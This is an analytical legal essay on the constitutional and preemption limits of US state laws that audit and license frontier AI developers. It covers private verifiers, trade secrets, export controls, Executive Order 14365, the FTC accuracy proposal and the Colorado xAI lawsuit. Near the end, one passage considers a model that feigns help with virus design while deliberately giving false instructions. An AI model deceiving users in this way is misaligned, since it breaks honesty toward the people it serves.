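| Disclosure duty | The developer predicts how likely a catastrophe is and says why the risk is acceptable | The developer lists its tests, their results and the safeguards in use |
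| Compliance audit | The developer publishes the auditor's criticism as part of its own statement | The auditor reports to an agency, which publishes the report |
| Adequacy assessment | The developer publicly defends its rejection of the assessor's advice | The developer tells the regulator which recommendations it has adopted |
| Approval requirement | An official may block a model that gives harmful answers, with no deadline | An official may block a model that fails listed security tests, and must act within 30 days |

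The safer versions leave out the developer's own forecast, which might be the most useful sentence in the report, since a list of test results doesn't tell an ordinary reader whether a model is dangerous. A legislature that wants the forecast can require it in a separate section that is severable, meaning a court can strike it down and leave the other duties in force. SB 253 has a severability clause, but the Ninth Circuit still sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the rest of the law can survive without the part on third-party emissions. WilmerHale warns that if it cannot, companies' duty to report their own emissions could be struck down too, even though the court found that duty likely constitutional.

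## Private approvers and access to company secrets

Few state agencies employ people who could judge whether a frontier model is safe, so a legislature that wants an outside check will probably give the work to a private body. Illinois relies on private auditors, and California will designate private independent verification organizations (IVOs). This creates two legal problems. A private body may gain power over a company without any public duty to use it fairly, and it may need to see secrets the company would not show its investors.

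### Reporting, triggering and vetoing

The first problem depends on the legal effect of the private body's opinion. An Illinois auditor's report does not change anyone's legal rights. If the attorney general sued over it, a court would decide for itself whether the developer had broken the law.

A verifier has more power if its finding starts a state process. For example, a statute might require an agency to hold a hearing within 30 days of a bad finding and allow it to suspend sales afterwards. The verifier can cause the developer expense and embarrassment, but the agency decides whether to suspend sales. If the statute instead requires the agency to suspend sales whenever the verifier reports a failure, the verifier makes that decision, even though the agency issues the order.

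An approver with a veto has the most power, because it can block a release just by not answering.

### Neighbors who could block a building

In *Eubank v. Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance that made officials carry out a private decision. Richmond, Virginia, required a city committee to set a building line on any block where the owners of two-thirds of the property asked for one. Eubank had a permit for his house, but its bay window projected about three feet past the line his neighbors then obtained, and the city fined him $25. Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that the committee could choose the line's distance from the street but could not refuse to set one. The neighbors had no standard to follow and could act from self-interest or on a whim. The Court held that the ordinance violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty or property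 without due process of law.

In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), neighbors held a direct veto. A charity in Seattle wanted to replace its home for about 14 poor elderly people with a larger one for 30, but needed written consent from the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet. Justice Pierce Butler objected that the neighbors followed no standard, had no official duty, could refuse for selfish reasons and were not subject to review. The Court ordered the city to issue the permit.

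States can still make some activities depend on private consent. Butler distinguished an earlier case in which Chicago banned billboards on residential blocks unless the owners of most of the frontage agreed. The evidence showed that billboards could endanger safety and decency, so the ban was valid and the neighbors' only power was to lift it. Seattle's ordinance, by contrast, implied that the home would do no harm. The Court also upheld a building line in *Gorieb v. Fox* (1927), where the city council itself kept the power to make exceptions.

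A state defending a private approver would compare frontier models to billboards. Its legislature could find that releasing unchecked models is dangerous, prohibit their release, and let an expert verifier lift the prohibition. The argument is reasonable, especially if the verifier must apply a published standard. But the billboard case doesn't help the state much if the verifier would profit from refusing approval.

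### Competitors as regulators

A private body's financial interest was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A federal law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with more than half of the country's mine workers, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private parties whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business. It held that no one may have the power to regulate another person's business, especially a competitor's.

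The Court has applied similar reasoning to official decision-makers. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), it reversed a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received a fee only if he convicted. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), it agreed that Alabama's optometry board could not hear cases against optometrists who worked for companies. The board consisted entirely of independent optometrists, who might gain business by revoking the licenses of these employees, nearly half of the state's optometrists.

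Someone who only starts a case is allowed a larger stake in its outcome than someone who decides it. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Court let a federal official propose child-labor fines even though his agency could recover its enforcement costs from the fines, because he acted more like a prosecutor than a judge and a neutral hearing officer decided disputed cases afresh. A verifier whose finding leads to an agency hearing could rely on this decision, but an approver with a veto could not, because that role is too much like a judge's.

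Federal antitrust law adds another limit. A state can usually replace competition with regulation, but a regulatory body controlled by people active in the market it regulates may be liable unless the state actively supervises it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule and refused to exempt a board of practicing dentists that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. A verification body run by frontier developers would need the same supervision.

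### Which limits bind states

Some of the limits in these cases apply only to the federal government, which is easy to overlook because legal writers often group the cases under the name "private nondelegation doctrine". *Carter Coal* rested on the Fifth Amendment's due process clause, which binds the federal government, but the Court cited *Eubank* and *Roberge*, which had applied the same principle to cities under the Fourteenth. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes objected that Congress had given away legislative power without setting standards and, independently, that the law unfairly let some producers bind others. A post on the legal blog Balkinization, *a modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017), likewise treats the Court's main point as due process rather than the separation of powers.

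The separation-of-powers limit concerns who may exercise the powers the Constitution gives to Congress, so it does not restrict state legislatures. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* describes it as restricting private actors' ability to exercise congressional power.

| Limit | Federal government | States |
|---|---|---|
| Due process: no unreviewable private power without standards | Yes, Fifth Amendment | Yes, Fourteenth Amendment |
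| Due process: no decision-maker with a substantial financial stake | Yes, Fifth Amendment | Yes, Fourteenth Amendment |
| Congress's powers must stay in public hands | Yes | No |
| State constitution's limits on giving away legislative power | No | Only in that state |

The Supreme Court applied the federal limit in 2025 to the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural and low-income customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private nonprofit, owned by an association of telecommunications companies, to estimate the fund's expenses and the companies' revenues. The FCC uses these figures to set the companies' required contributions. A federal appeals court had held the arrangement unconstitutional, partly because of the nonprofit's role.

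The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. According to the Harvard Law Review comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that an agency may ask private parties for recommendations as long as it keeps the power to decide. The FCC appointed the nonprofit's board, approved its budget and reviewed complaints about the nonprofit's actions without deferring to it. The nonprofit could not make policy, and only the FCC could set the contribution rate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but questioned whether the private nondelegation doctrine is viable.

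The decision doesn't bind states on this point, but it is a useful model for them. If a verifier only recommends and an agency makes the real decision, most of the objections in *Eubank* and *Roberge* no longer apply. The due process cases also apply to federal licensing of IVOs, so Congress could not avoid the problem by taking over licensing from the states.

### The Texas test

State constitutions can be stricter about delegating power to private parties. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court noted that state courts have often struck down such delegations. Utah's highest court, for example, rejected a law that let a utility veto the rate plan a public commission had adopted for it.

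The Texas case concerned an insect that cost the state's cotton growers about $20 million a year in lost crops. The legislature authorized a private foundation, run by elected growers, to eradicate it. The foundation could charge growers for the program and enter their land without permission, and growers who didn't pay could lose their crops. In the Lower Rio Grande Valley, it ran up a $9 million debt and kept charging growers to repay it even after they voted to end the program.

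The court set out eight factors for judging such delegations. The last column of this table shows how they apply to a hypothetical Texas law that requires companies to get a private body's approval before training a frontier model in the state.

| Factor | Boll weevil foundation | Private approver of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state meaningfully review its actions? | Against: no review of charges or debt | Depends on whether the developer can appeal |
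| Do those affected have a voice? | In favor: growers voted | Weak: developers do not choose the approver's leaders |
| Does it only make rules, or also apply them to individuals? | Against: it billed growers and entered their land | Against: it rules on each developer's model |
| Does it have a conflicting interest? | Against: board members grew cotton | Depends on who pays it |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | Not weighed: the court could remove that power separately | In favor, if only the state can punish |
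| Is its power narrow? | Inconclusive | In favor, if limited to catastrophic risk |
| Does it have special expertise? | Against, but the growers' vote made up for it | In favor, if the state licenses only experts |
| Did the legislature set adequate standards? | Against: almost none on charges or debt | Depends on the statute |

A delegation need not satisfy every factor, but the foundation failed most of them and the court struck down the statute. The approver would do better than the foundation on expertise but probably worse on representation, because a safety check is of little use if developers elect their own checkers. Whether the delegation to the approver survived in court would depend heavily on review, independence and standards, which the legislature can control.

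A verifier without a veto might also face this test. According to Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's opinion *KP-0133*, a court first asks whether a private body has received legislative authority, which can include "ascertaining conditions upon which existing laws may operate". A verifier would arguably have that authority if its finding automatically suspended a developer's right to train, but probably not if the agency were free to reject its report.

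The boll weevil decision did not end private regulation in Texas. The legislature quickly amended the law so that the eradication program could continue, and the article *Delegations to Private Entities* (2001) concludes that fears about the decision were probably overstated. But the court used the same test in a later case about landowners' plans to protect water quality, and the landowners' powers failed it too, according to an earlier opinion from the Texas Attorney General (2001).

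### Standards, independence and review

A legislature can make similar fixes in advance by publishing the standard the approver must apply, such as a list of required security measures and dangerous-capability tests. The approver then has less room to act in its own interest, and the developer can show where the approver went wrong. A standard that required only "adequate safety" would give the approver almost as much freedom as Seattle gave the charity's neighbors.

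Conflict rules should cover money from the developer's rivals as well as from the developer. Illinois bars financial interests between an auditor and the company it audits, which is reasonable for an auditor who only reports. But an approver could favor a rival even with no financial tie to the applicant.

The developer also needs written reasons, a prompt appeal to an agency and a further appeal to a court. The agency should examine the evidence afresh, because an appeal adds little protection if the agency defers to the approver. But the state turned to private experts because its agency had too few experts of its own. The agency could keep a small permanent staff that can question the approver's work and use outside advisers for difficult cases, which may be the least expensive way to make the appeal meaningful.

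### Searching a developer's records

An auditor or approver may want to see a model's weights, unpublished test results, access logs and staff messages. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches and protects business records as well as homes. It does not restrict purely private searches, but in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that railroads carried out under federal rules. It is less clear whether the amendment applies to an auditor that a developer hires to comply with state law, but a careful legislature would assume that it does.

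The leading decision on business records is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court did not object to the record-keeping, but it struck down the inspection rule because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. As long as owners could contest it, the police could have used an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without showing that anyone has broken the law.

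The rule is looser for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect inspections without a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels because running one does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public. A state could argue that training a frontier model does pose such a risk, and cite the text of its frontier AI law as support.

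Developers would answer that states have regulated frontier models only since 2026, while governments have regulated liquor for centuries. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court refused to treat the length of regulation as decisive, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never count as closely regulated. Even in a closely regulated industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the statute must limit when inspectors come and what they examine. A court would probably more readily accept a scheduled check of listed security records than an unannounced search of every engineer's messages.

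States can require audits without winning this argument if they let a developer challenge a request before a judge or hearing officer and suspend penalties until there is a ruling. In Illinois, a developer that thinks an auditor has asked for too much can argue that the material is not "reasonably necessary" when the attorney general sues, but by then it already risks a penalty. The law would be easier to defend in court if it offered a quick way to settle the dispute before then.

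### Trade secrets as property

A lawful search can still lead to an unlawful disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to a federal law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use and disclose data the company had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them for public use. The result depended on what the government had promised when it received the data:

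- **From 1972 to 1978**, the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so later disclosure could be a taking.
- **After the law changed in 1978**, companies knew that the agency might disclose some of their data. A company that submitted it anyway, in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide, had no claim.

A state might therefore warn developers that it will publish whatever they submit, then treat their decision to sell there as consent. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows why that is risky. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and the state could publish the lists if doing so might improve public health. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, blocked the requirement. In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella did not accept that a state could make companies give up valuable secrets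 merely to keep selling a legal product.

The Supreme Court has since read *Monsanto* narrowly. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides and held that permission to sell raisins is not a special government benefit for which farmers must give up part of their crop. A frontier model is arguably closer to a pesticide, but a developer would reply that a chatbot is more like raisins because millions of people use it for ordinary tasks.

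Confidential access is much safer than publication because the developer keeps most of a secret's value if the auditor who reads it has a binding duty not to use or reveal it. Illinois lets companies redact trade secrets before they publish an audit report. Testing on the developer's own servers would avoid giving the auditor a copy of the weights. If an auditor leaked a secret in breach of its duties, the developer would have a strong claim against the auditor but probably a weak takings claim against the state, because the state had not authorized the leak.

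### Classified and export-controlled material

Confidentiality terms don't help if federal law forbids the developer from showing the auditor the material. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may involve classified information from government experts. Under the Atomic Energy Act, data on nuclear weapons design can be classified even if a private company produced it, so a model's correct answer might be classified too. To see such results, an auditor needs a federal security clearance and an official reason to know them.

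A state cannot grant a federal security clearance. The Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question the executive branch's decision to refuse one. The federal government does give clearances to some state officials and private experts, so an audit could cover classified tests if federal officials cooperated. If they did not, a state law ordering the developer to hand over the results would conflict with federal secrecy law, which would prevail.

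Export controls usually depend on citizenship rather than clearance. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, though permanent residents and some refugees are exempt. An auditing firm might need a federal license before a Canadian biologist on its staff could read certain test results. The rules can change quickly. In January 2025, the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May it said it would rescind them.

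These barriers mainly affect tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, which are among the reasons states passed these laws. An auditor can still check most security practices, access logs and incident procedures. For those tests, a state could accept an unclassified statement from a federal agency that they took place and require the auditor to list what it could not see.

### A verifier paid by a rival

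Suppose a state forbids developers from releasing a frontier model without a certificate from a licensed private verifier. A developer applies, but the only available verifier earns 40 percent of its income consulting for a competitor that plans to launch its own model the same month. After reviewing the applicant's records for six weeks, the verifier refuses the certificate without giving reasons, and the statute provides no appeal.

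The developer could ask a federal court to stop state officials from enforcing the ban. It would cite *Roberge* because the verifier refused without reasons or review, and *Carter Coal* and *Gibson* because the verifier had a financial reason to help a competitor. It would probably win on those grounds, without needing to show that the model was safe or that the refusal was a prior restraint on speech. It would have to bring any claim under the state's own constitution in state court, because under *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), federal courts generally cannot order state officials to follow state law.

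A developer that wins in court might not be able to release its model immediately. The Supreme Court ordered Seattle to issue the charity's permit because nothing suggested that the home would harm anyone. A judge who had heard evidence that a model might help build biological weapons would be more likely to order someone independent to make a new decision.

The case is closer if an agency must hear an appeal within 30 days and decide afresh. The state would argue, as in *Jerrico*, that the verifier only starts the process. But if the ban stays in force during the appeal, the refusal does harm before the agency decides. A developer expecting $10 million a day in sales would lose $300 million over 30 days, while its rival sold without competition. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a later trial before a neutral judge did not excuse a biased first one. The state would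 be safer if the verifier could only recommend a refusal, and the agency had to adopt the recommendation before it took effect.

The developer would also worry that the verifier might pass its secrets to the rival. The developer could sue both companies if that happened, but it might never find out. The state could prevent much of this by disqualifying any verifier that had recently worked for a competitor. But there are so few frontier developers that almost every experienced verifier may have worked for one of them. A more practical rule would let verifiers audit several developers for a fee but not consult for any of them, and would keep staff who had seen one developer's secrets off audits of its rivals.

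## What the President and federal agencies can do without Congress

The constitutional limits on state laws apply even if the federal government does nothing. Preemption also lets the federal government displace state laws that are otherwise valid. This usually takes an act of Congress, but Congress has not passed one for frontier AI. The Trump administration has therefore tried since December 2025 to restrain state AI laws with existing executive powers.

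### Preemption by implication

Some federal statutes expressly override state law. Others don't mention state law, but courts may still find that they displace it by implication. This can happen in three situations:

- Conflict: a company cannot obey both laws. Suppose a federal regulation barred developers from giving outsiders a copy of certain models' weights, while a state law required them to give one to an auditor.
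- Obstacle: a company could obey both laws, but the state law would defeat what Congress was trying to achieve.
- Field: Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules.

In all three situations, only a federal law can displace state law. The Supreme Court made this point in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had convicted three restaurant workers of identity theft for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms. The workers, who had no legal right to work in the United States, argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal decisions about how to enforce immigration law. The Court rejected their argument 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

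A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Federal Communications Commission tried to make states use its method of depreciating telephone equipment when they set local rates. The Supreme Court held that Congress had left that subject to the states, and that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it.

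An executive order usually does not bind states, because it is an instruction to federal officials. A governor who ignores one breaks no law unless the order rests on a power over states that Congress or the Constitution gave the President.

### Nuclear plants and uranium mines

States have kept a good deal of authority over nuclear power, even though Congress has regulated it much more thoroughly than AI. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a federal agency licenses reactors and decides whether they are safe. In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that there was a federally approved way to dispose of their waste permanently, and two utilities sued.

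In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, so California could not have stopped construction out of fear of radiation. But Congress had left states their traditional power to decide whether they needed more electricity and what it should cost. California argued that reactors with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, which would make them a bad investment. The Court accepted this economic purpose and declined to investigate whether the state had another motive.

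The utilities also argued that California was obstructing Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power. The Court replied that Congress had not meant to promote it "at all costs". The Trump administration's argument about AI is similar but weaker, because the President set the goal of American AI dominance by executive order, without a command from Congress.

*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) concerned a company that wanted to mine a large uranium deposit in Virginia, where state law banned uranium mining. Federal law covers uranium processing and the storage of the resulting waste but leaves mining on private land to the states. The company claimed Virginia's real aim was to prevent radiation hazards from processing and waste. The Court upheld the ban 6–3. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three justices, refused to examine the legislators' motives and warned against preemption based on "some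 brooding federal interest". Three others agreed with the result but thought his discussion of motives went further than the case required.

The nuclear cases help states mainly because AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. No federal agency licenses frontier models or decides whether they are safe enough to train, so a state audit requirement would not intrude on a field reserved for federal regulation.

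If Congress reserved AI safety regulation for the federal government, as it did with nuclear safety, state frontier AI laws would be more vulnerable to preemption than California's nuclear law was. California could defend that law on economic grounds, but the frontier laws are openly about preventing catastrophes. A state would need a different kind of rule, perhaps one requiring companies that supply AI to hospitals to show that their service is reliable. It might also keep its liability law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal nuclear safety rules did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, because Congress had expected such lawsuits to continue.

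### Foreign policy and national security

The administration describes AI development as a race with foreign adversaries, so it might argue that states interfere with foreign policy when they slow developers down. The Supreme Court has struck down state laws on similar grounds, but in both leading modern cases the federal government had taken more specific action than declaring a policy.

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that penalized companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Burma. After the state passed its law, Congress imposed its own sanctions, which the President could tighten or lift as Burma's behavior changed. The Court unanimously held that the state law undermined this flexibility. This was an ordinary case of obstacle preemption, because the state law interfered with a federal statute.

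*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more useful to the administration, because the Court struck down a state disclosure law that no federal statute preempted. California required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families collect on them. President Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a fund of 10 billion marks. The Court held, 5–4, that California's law interfered with that approach.

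A developer could cite *Garamendi* against a law that makes it publish risk assessments, but it would need something comparable to the German agreement. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court said this line of cases involves agreements that settle claims against foreign governments or citizens, which it called "a narrow set of circumstances". It held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas reopen a death-penalty case to comply with an international court's judgment.

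General statements about competition with foreign countries carry even less legal weight. In *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld California's method of taxing multinational companies, even though foreign governments and federal officials had objected to it, because the officials' statements did not have the force of law.

The administration would have a better case for displacing a state law that conflicted with a specific federal commitment. Suppose the President agreed with another country that neither would reveal how its models perform on certain biological weapons tests. If a state then required developers to publish those results, the agreement might displace that requirement, but it would not displace a duty to hire an auditor or protect whistleblowers.

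Export controls have a stronger legal basis, because Congress has authorized them by statute. In June 2026, the administration imposed controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department fully rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. If such controls are valid, no state can require a developer to release anything they forbid it to release, but they would not affect most of a state audit.

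### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order calls on Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Until Congress does so, it directs federal officials to act against state laws that the administration considers excessive. The order gives five main assignments.

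| Assignment | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: form a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Formed on January 9; the department later joined a case in Colorado |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Commerce Department: make states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Apparently no list to apply this to |
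| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Deadline apparently not running |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law on deception preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1; not final |

#### The task force

In *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the US Attorney General created the task force and repeated the order's grounds for suing states. The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

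The preemption argument has little legal basis, because no existing federal regulation sets general safety duties for frontier developers. The commerce argument faces the same difficulties as the pork producers' challenge in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. It is also a slightly odd argument for the federal government to make, since Congress can override a burdensome state law whenever it chooses.

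Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force cannot displace a state law by itself. The article contrasts the task force's approach with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress expressly barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. A developer that stopped complying with California's law because of the memo would still owe the penalties. But a state has to spend money defending against even a weak lawsuit, and the prospect of one may make legislators more cautious.

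#### The list of onerous laws

The Commerce Department's list would not itself penalize developers or states, but it would identify targets for the task force and the funding restrictions. It must include at least laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The California, New York and Illinois frontier laws are obvious candidates for the second category because they require disclosures.

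The department missed its March deadline and had still not published the list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) summarized the situation that spring. Broadband Breakfast's late November review of the year's federal attempts to override state AI laws did not mention a list.

The order also lists subjects that federal preemption should leave alone, including child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the legislation that the order directs the President's advisers to draft, so the task force could still sue over a state child-safety law.

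#### Broadband money

The order threatens states' funding from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, a roughly $42 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. It targets "non-deployment funds", which states could use for purposes other than building networks. The order also tells agencies to consider whether they can attach similar conditions to other grants. A state that already had an objectionable AI law might then have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money.

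The legal theory is that the federal government may attach conditions to the grants it gives states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the Court required that conditions be unambiguous, related to the program's purpose and not coercive.

The requirement of clear terms comes from *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), an earlier ruling in the same dispute as the 1984 decision on federal courts and state law. The Court compared federal grants to contracts, which a state can accept only if it knows the terms. The states joined the broadband program under a statute with no condition about AI laws, and the Commerce Department announced each state's share in 2023. It is hard to argue that the states agreed to a condition that first appeared in an executive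 order more than two years later.

The order tries to meet the requirement that conditions relate to the program by having the Commerce Department explain how fragmented AI rules threaten the growth of applications that need fast networks. The connection is thin, because an Illinois audit of a developer in San Francisco has very little to do with bringing fiber to a farm in southern Illinois.

Another problem is that the President has no general power to add conditions to money that Congress has appropriated. This did not arise in *Dole* because Congress itself had imposed the condition. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit ruled against an earlier Trump order that threatened to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorized that condition. The AI order applies the broadband restriction only "to the maximum extent allowed by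 Federal law", and federal law may not allow much of it.

The threat may have influenced states anyway. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws that year by July 1, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025. The total number of laws fell much less, from 121 to 109. States with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, compared with $921 million for the others. This gap could suggest that states with more money at stake held back, but it depends on California, which had not yet enacted an AI law in 2026. Brennen expected California to do so, which would reverse the pattern, with averages of $874 million for states with new AI laws and $780 million for the others.

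#### The Federal Communications Commission

The order asks the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the five assignments, this one is the most relevant to the frontier laws, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties. A valid federal regulation could displace some of those duties without a new statute.

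A federal agency's rule can override state law only if Congress gave the agency the authority to issue it. Congress gave the FCC power over interstate communication by wire and radio. A chatbot's answers travel that way, but so do bank transfers and medical records, and that doesn't give the FCC power to regulate banking or health care. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have decided for themselves what such statutes mean instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

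The FCC has already lost a similar argument about internet providers. In 2018, it repealed most of its rules on how they treat traffic and tried to stop states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the blanket ban on state rules. The FCC had concluded that it lacked the authority to impose such rules, and the court held that it could not preempt state law in an area it had no authority to regulate. The FCC would have a weaker case for an AI disclosure standard, because AI developers are not even telephone or internet companies.

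#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the order directed the FTC to explain when that prohibition preempts state laws requiring changes to a model's "truthful outputs". On July 1, 2026, more than three months after the deadline, the agency published a proposed policy statement and accepted comments on it until July 31.

The FTC reasons that people expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward some other goal. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that this might be deceptive even if the company does it to comply with a state law. The company could not then obey both the state and the federal government, so the state law would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal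 regulatory scheme", according to the policy statement quoted in the FTC's (2026) announcement.

This is a conflict preemption argument, and its weak point is the claim that state and federal law conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's concern as undisclosed objectives. A company could usually avoid deceiving users by telling them what it has done. For example, if a state required a hiring tool to discount an applicant's address, the company could say so on the screen and satisfy both governments.

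The statement would also have limited legal force, because an agency's opinion about preemption does not bind courts, particularly if Congress never asked for it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's announced view that its approval of a drug's label preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Court upheld a state-law award to a patient who had lost her arm after an injection.

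Two advocacy groups objected to the statement during the comment period. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argued that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws and had not shown that complying with such a law deceives anyone. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, agreed that the statement exceeds the agency's authority. It also argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

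The proposal's main example was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The three states' frontier laws fit the theory even less well, because none requires a developer to change its model's outputs.

A future state law that required models not to help anyone design a dangerous virus might raise a problem under the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, depending on how a company complied. A model that openly refused would deceive nobody, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no problem under the statement. A model that appeared to help but gave wrong instructions would be a harder case. This might be an effective safeguard, but the company would have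 arranged for the model to give a false answer. The company could reduce the legal risk by warning users in its terms of service that the model may do this, though the warning would also alert the people the company was trying to mislead.

### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, seemed likely to be the first real test of the administration's position. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $20,000. The legislature had already postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

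xAI sued on April 9. It raised four constitutional claims, which Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, describes. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated the guarantee of equal protection because it exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The second claim could have produced a useful precedent for the frontier laws, since xAI has its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado. xAI did not argue that federal law preempted the statute.

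On April 24, the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The court allowed it to join, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports. The Justice Department (2026) relied only on equal protection and did not argue preemption either. Its announcement did not mention the new task force. Even a complete federal victory on equal protection grounds would have had little effect on audits of frontier developers, because such audits do not classify people by race or sex.

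Three days later, a magistrate judge put the case on hold at the parties' joint request. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) prevents Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law, or any replacement enacted in the same session, until the court rules on xAI's request to block it. The order also exempts violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling. The judge granted it because the parties wanted it and it would save them money, not because he thought xAI was likely to win.

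Colorado then replaced the law. The new bill, SB 26-189, passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, according to LawFuel, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. It is narrower and relies mainly on notices. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, it removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may make some or all of the claims moot. Courts do not normally decide whether a repealed law was constitutional.

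Cahill notes that a working group convened by Polis published a proposed amendment on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued. The lawsuit therefore did not start the rewrite, though it may have sped up the legislature's work.

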